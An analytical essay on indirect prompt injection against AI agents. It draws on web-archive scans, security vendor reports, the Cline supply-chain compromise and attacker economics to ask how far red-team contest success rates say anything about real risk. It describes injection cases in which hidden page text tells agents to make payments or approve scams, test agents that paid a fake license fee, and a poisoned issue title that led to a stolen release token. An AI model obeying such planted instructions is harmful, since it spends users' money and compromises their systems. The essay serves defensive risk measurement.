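Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) counted injections in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They reviewed all 31,206 matches, often in groups of similar ones, and accepted 15,387 as injections. About eight pages per million in the archive contained one.

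| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Some injections had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

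Website operators placed 78% of the injections on their own sites. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but an operator who hides a request for random numbers in their own site's code is probably trying to spoil the data for companies that copy the site. Counting all 15,387 injections as attacks would therefore include many that operators placed to defend their own websites.

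The researchers also tested whether the injections worked. They asked 13 models to summarize 100 pages, each with a different injection and presented in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. The two closed models followed the injection in 0.6% of their runs. The models had no tools, so a successful injection might only have made the model write its summary in German.

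#### What the scans miss

Khodayari and colleagues searched for injections that used known phrases. They report that 99% of the injections they found told the model to drop its current task, and that 54 templates covered 95% of them. Both figures would probably be lower if the search had also found injections with unfamiliar wording.

A scan for well-known phrases could greatly undercount skilled attacks. Suppose the web contains 100 injections by skilled attackers, and 90 of them avoid those phrases. If the scan finds the other ten among 15,000 crude injections, the measured share of skilled attacks would be about 0.07%, when the true share is about 0.7%.

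Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and neither scan covered private emails or company documents. A malicious site can show its injection only to AI agents and give the archive a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for these reasons. Both scans found that data theft is rare, but they searched the same archive in similar ways, so they would tend to miss the same attacks.

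SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point detected indirect injections in nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, after a fivefold rise between March and May 2026. That is more than 1,000 times the share of archived pages with an injection. Agents may encounter malicious text more often than the archive suggests, but false alarms could also explain much of the difference. If 0.1% of prompts contained an injection and the detector wrongly flagged 0.9% of the rest, it would flag about 1% of all prompts.

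Some attacks need no injected text. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a study of files that websites publish for AI models to read. On 120 sites, these files pointed to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and uploaded harmless test packages. Within an hour, a machine that had run one of the packages contacted the researchers' server. An attacker could have done the same, and a search for suspicious phrases would not have detected it.

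### Attempts to make agents pay

Security companies have looked more specifically for dangerous pages. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, describes 12 live cases. One page advertised "military glasses" and contained 24 hidden injections meant to make AI ad reviewers approve the scam. Another contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Of all Unit 42's detections, 28.6% were aimed at producing irrelevant output, 14.2% at destroying data and 6.2% at making unauthorized payments.

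Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker seems to want, so a request to delete a database counts as critical even if it has no chance of working. The team knew of no confirmed case of an injection like the one in the glasses advertisement fooling an ad reviewer in real use.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for known phrases. One is the same $5,000 request, so the two reports aren't entirely separate evidence. The attackers' intentions are also uncertain. Sewani classes one injection as an attempt to steal a secret key, but its text mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise. A comment beside another injection calls it "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as a disguise, though it may have been a joke.

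Sewani found similar wording on several sites and thinks it points to organized tools, but people copying a popular prank would also produce similar wording. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Two scams in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, look more deliberate. In one, a fake documentation page tells coding agents that they need a $3 license to fix an error, and supplies a payment link. Its creator had ten GitHub projects leading to similar sites, one of which is also among Unit 42's cases. Zscaler built an agent that could make payments in a closed test environment, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models, four of which paid.

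The other scam used a site that impersonated a cryptocurrency service and included instructions for AI systems to recommend it. No model accepted the fake site when it was also given the official one. Without the official site, one model accepted the fake when given other sources as well, and another did when given the fake alone. A contest scenario that leaves out information an agent would normally have could therefore make the agent look more vulnerable than it is.

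Zscaler did not document any agent paying either scammer. The cryptocurrency account in the first scam had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam requested. But an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says the campaigns caused financial losses. A loss estimate based on counting entries like this would include some losses that nobody has shown to be real.

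The license scam succeeded much more often in Zscaler's test than ordinary web injections did in Khodayari and colleagues' test. The tests differed in many ways, but the scam also suited the agent's task, since software sometimes requires a license. The best competition attacks also fit the agent's task. A low success rate for crude web injections is therefore weak evidence about attacks designed for a particular kind of agent.

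### Confirmed compromises

The clearest case of an attacker compromising an agent in real use involved the coding agent Cline, whose developers used an AI system to sort problem reports submitted on GitHub. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the researcher Adnan Khan revealed on February 9, 2026 that an injection in one of these reports could start a chain of attacks ending in control of Cline's releases.

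The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that Cline ignored Khan's last private email two days before he went public with the flaw. The developers fixed it about 30 minutes after he did. But somebody else had already submitted a series of test reports on January 31. According to the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested only a copy of the project.

On February 17, an unknown attacker published an unauthorized version of Cline that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of developers who updated during the next eight hours. Rizwan writes in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that the attacker used a stolen access token, which Cline traced to the injection flaw, and that the release contained no malicious code. Cline's developers had fixed the flaw eight days before the release, so the attacker had presumably stolen the token before the fix.

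In this attack, the injection went into the title of a problem report, so a scan of web pages would not have found it. A competition could easily include such an injection, but the attacker then had to exploit weaknesses in how Cline stored files and credentials. A contest that stops once the agent takes one harmful action would miss those weaknesses. Khan had also tried to report the flaw, so Cline could have learned of it by reading his emails, without offering a large bounty.

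Researchers have shown that many other companies are exposed. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes a test in which the security company Tenet planted fake error reports for coding agents to read. By June 17, 2026, agents at more than 100 companies had run Tenet's harmless test code. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, since the agents were in real use, but it doesn't show that criminals were using the method.

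Attackers have also used coding agents in ways that may not require manipulating the model. Bharat Threat Feed's *AI Threat Watch* (2026) reports that a worm spread through shared code in June and stole developers' credentials. It ran when a developer opened an infected project in a coding agent or in VS Code, an ordinary code editor. Since it worked in both, it may have relied on the programs' startup settings rather than on prompt injection. A contest that tests only how a model responds to text would miss such an attack.

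There is even less evidence about government attackers. Google's threat intelligence group reported that, in late 2025, it had not seen advanced hacking groups directly attack leading models or generative AI products. A group that quietly stole one official's documents might not appear in anyone's data.

### Why attackers settle for easy methods

Criminals have good reason to keep using old attacks. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2022), Allodi, Massacci and Williams assume that a new attack has a large fixed cost, and that it earns extra money only from targets the old attack can't reach. In a simplified version, switching to a new attack pays when:

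N × g × (y − x) > F

Here N is the number of targets, g the gain from each success, x and y the shares of targets on which the old and new attacks work, and F the cost of developing the new one. Suppose a criminal has 100,000 targets worth $1 each and could spend $20,000 on a new attack that works on half of them. The criminal does better to keep the old attack until it works on fewer than 30% of targets.

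The model predicts that large-scale attackers will mostly use one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. The researchers found support for all three predictions in two million attack records.

Attackers do not exploit most software flaws. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) found signs of exploitation between July 2016 and the end of 2022 for 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, about 6%. The true share is probably higher, since security products detect only the attacks they recognize. If agent flaws follow a similar pattern, real attackers will never use most of the attacks that competitions collect.

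Criminals are at least preparing to use some of these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that people on closed forums are developing and advertising tools for indirect injection, including through calendar invitations. Prices start at about $150 a month, according to Underhill, though an advertisement doesn't prove that anyone is buying. Tarre (2026) reports in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that, in Proofpoint's view, attackers still rely on methods that target people because those methods work.

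That preference could change quickly. Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 emails and gains $50 from each success. An ordinary scam that fools 1% of recipients earns $5,000. If 5% of recipients use an email agent and an injection fools 2% of those agents, the injection earns only $500. If half of the recipients used agents and the injection fooled 5% of them, it would earn $12,500. A criminal can also try both at once, as in the license scam that Zscaler found, which offered the same payment options to human visitors.

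AI tools may also make attackers less reluctant to develop new methods. In the earlier example, if the new attack cost $1,000 instead of $20,000, the criminal would switch once the old one worked on fewer than 49% of targets. Google expects injection attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because automation makes them cheaper and partly because agents can now do more for an attacker who controls them.

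### How participants differ from attackers

| | Contest participant | Real attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The harmful outcome the organizer chose | Money, information, disruption or a joke |
| Knowledge | May see the user's request and the agent's response | Usually has to guess the request, but can often practice on a personal account |
| Number of tries | Often hundreds, at little cost | One against some targets, thousands against others |
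| Fear of detection | Failed attempts have few consequences | May lose accounts, lose the attack or face arrest |
| Reuse | Moves a working attack to new models and scenarios | Uses it on as many profitable victims as possible |

The difference in goals affects which attacks people write. Leaking confidential information was one of the four kinds of failure in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, so many participants worked on it. Only 13 of the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues found tried to steal data. Organizers are right to test serious harms even if they are rare. But doing so means that the share of contest attacks aimed at data theft reflects the organizers' choices.

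An attacker who fears detection may save a good method. Suppose a method would bring in $50,000 from future victims, and each use carries a 2% risk that a defender discovers and blocks it. Each use then costs the attacker $1,000 on average, which is more than a $500 target would bring in. The attacker would use a less valuable method on that target and save the better one for targets worth more. As a result, the most effective attacks may be rare in the data that security companies collect, even when the attackers who have them are active.

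Unlike real attackers, contest participants earn nothing from a better attack until they submit it. Contests are therefore useful for finding strong methods, but not for learning how often anyone uses them. Contest attacks also seem more varied than those on the web. The largest family in the Arena's benchmark made up 2.4% of its attacks, while the most common template on the web made up 23% of the injections found there. The real difference may be smaller, because the two studies grouped texts differently and the web study's search for known phrases exaggerates repetition.

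### From a contest rate to a real one

Suppose 90% of attempts in a contest use a familiar trick that succeeds 0.2% of the time, and the other 10% use a better method that succeeds 5% of the time. The overall attack success rate is:

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.68%

If real attackers used the two methods equally often, they would succeed 2.6% of the time. The agent is the same in both cases, but the rate is almost four times as high.

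Reweighting replaces the contest's mix of attacks with the real one. It gives the right answer if the company knows the real mix and each method works as often for attackers as it did for participants. The second condition requires methods to be defined fairly narrowly. For example, "emails that claim to come from an administrator" might succeed 5% of the time for participants who can read the user's request first, but 1% of the time for an attacker who can't.

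The contest also needs enough attempts of each kind. If the 5% comes from five successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%. Even if the company knew the rate for the familiar trick exactly, the overall rate for an even mix would be between about 0.9% and 5.7%. Reweighting adds to this uncertainty when it gives a large weight to a kind of attack that few participants tried.

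Weighting can't account for a type of attack that nobody tried in the competition, because that type has no measured success rate. Suppose 5% of real attacks arrive in calendar invitations, which the competition didn't include, and the other 95% succeed 2.6% of the time. The overall success rate could be anywhere from 2.5%, if the calendar attacks never work, to 7.5%, if they always do. More email attempts wouldn't narrow that range, because they don't measure how often calendar attacks succeed.

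The real mix of attack methods is hard to learn, and it can change in response to the defenses. If attackers discovered that one method worked 25 times as often as another, many would switch to it, and the overall success rate would move toward 5%. If the company blocked that method, they would switch to another. A reweighted rate is therefore an estimate for a particular period, and the company should recalculate it with recent data. Logs from its own product would be better for this than public web scans because they cover the emails and documents its agent reads. But logs contain undetected attacks, so people would need to review a random sample as well as the messages that filters had flagged.

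### What contest results can support

One success in a competition is enough to show that an attack is possible, however rare it is in real life, as long as the judge was right to count it. This is true even when participants were unusually skilled or had more information than a real attacker would. A company can then test the attack on its own product, with the filters and permissions that customers have.

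Contests can also rank models tested under the same rules, but the ranking may depend on the mix of attacks. The table adds a second, hypothetical model to the earlier example.

| | Familiar trick | Better method | Contest mix (90% and 10%) | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2% | 5% | 0.68% | 2.6% |
| Model B | 0.8% | 1% | 0.82% | 0.9% |

Model A wins the contest, but attackers who used both methods equally would succeed almost three times as often against it as against Model B. A ranking holds for every mix of methods only if one model does better against each method. Organizers should therefore publish success rates by method as well as overall, so that buyers who expect a different mix can see whether the ranking would change.

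If organizers run the same set of attacks on every model, the evidence about whether attacks transfer between models depends less on what participants chose to do. When an attack made for one model also works on five others, the developers of all six have a common problem, even if no criminal has noticed it. The share of attacks that transfer is harder to generalize because it depends on which attacks the organizers selected.

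Contest results are much less useful for estimating losses. A company's expected loss is roughly the number of attacks times the share that succeed times the average harm per success. With 10,000 attacks a month and $100 of harm per success, a 0.68% success rate costs $6,800 a month and a 2.6% rate costs $26,000. But if the company doesn't know whether it faces 1,000 attacks a month or 100,000, that uncertainty affects the estimate far more than the choice between the two rates. Contests provide no information about the number of attacks and little about the harm per success.

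Nor does a contest without successes prove that an agent is safe, since participants may not have tried the right kind of attack.

### Whether contests overstate the danger

Organizers can reply that a company wants to repair a flaw before criminals learn to use it, so it makes sense to pay people who are ahead of criminals rather than imitate the average attacker. Google's scan gives this argument some support, since researchers had published data-theft methods in 2025 that web attackers were not yet using widely in early 2026. But attackers may never adopt those methods if simpler ones are good enough. The company can't know in advance, and a cheap repair is worth making either way.

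Dziemian and colleagues claim that contest success rates are an upper bound on real ones, but they limit this claim to single-turn attacks in the Arena. Some features of contests tend to raise the rate, including artificial scenarios, disabled filters and participants' extra knowledge.

A competition's attack success rate is an average over all attempts, including failed experiments. A real attacker can experiment on their own account and send victims only the finished attack. In the Arena, 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet at least half of the winning attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again when the organizers reran them. Suppose an attacker sends one of these attacks to many people, and only one in ten has an agent in a similar situation. If the attack works half the time on those agents and never on the others, it succeeds 5% of the time, ten times the competition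 rate.

The Cline case suggests that some attackers do practice, because someone submitted test reports 17 days before the unauthorized release. Attackers may also accept outcomes that the Arena's rules reject, such as a theft that the user notices afterwards.

Some real attackers could do better than a competition's best participants. A government could spend six months on one official's AI assistant, learn how that person writes, and combine a prompt injection with a conventional software flaw. A few dozen skilled people working for three weeks would probably produce attacks stronger than an ordinary criminal's but weaker than that government's.

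Organizers could measure the danger from finished attacks more directly. After a contest, they could ask each leading participant to choose one attack, then run it many times in new, unseen scenarios with the product's normal filters on, without letting participants revise the text. The resulting success rate would be a better guide to what happens when a capable attacker sends the same message to thousands of people.
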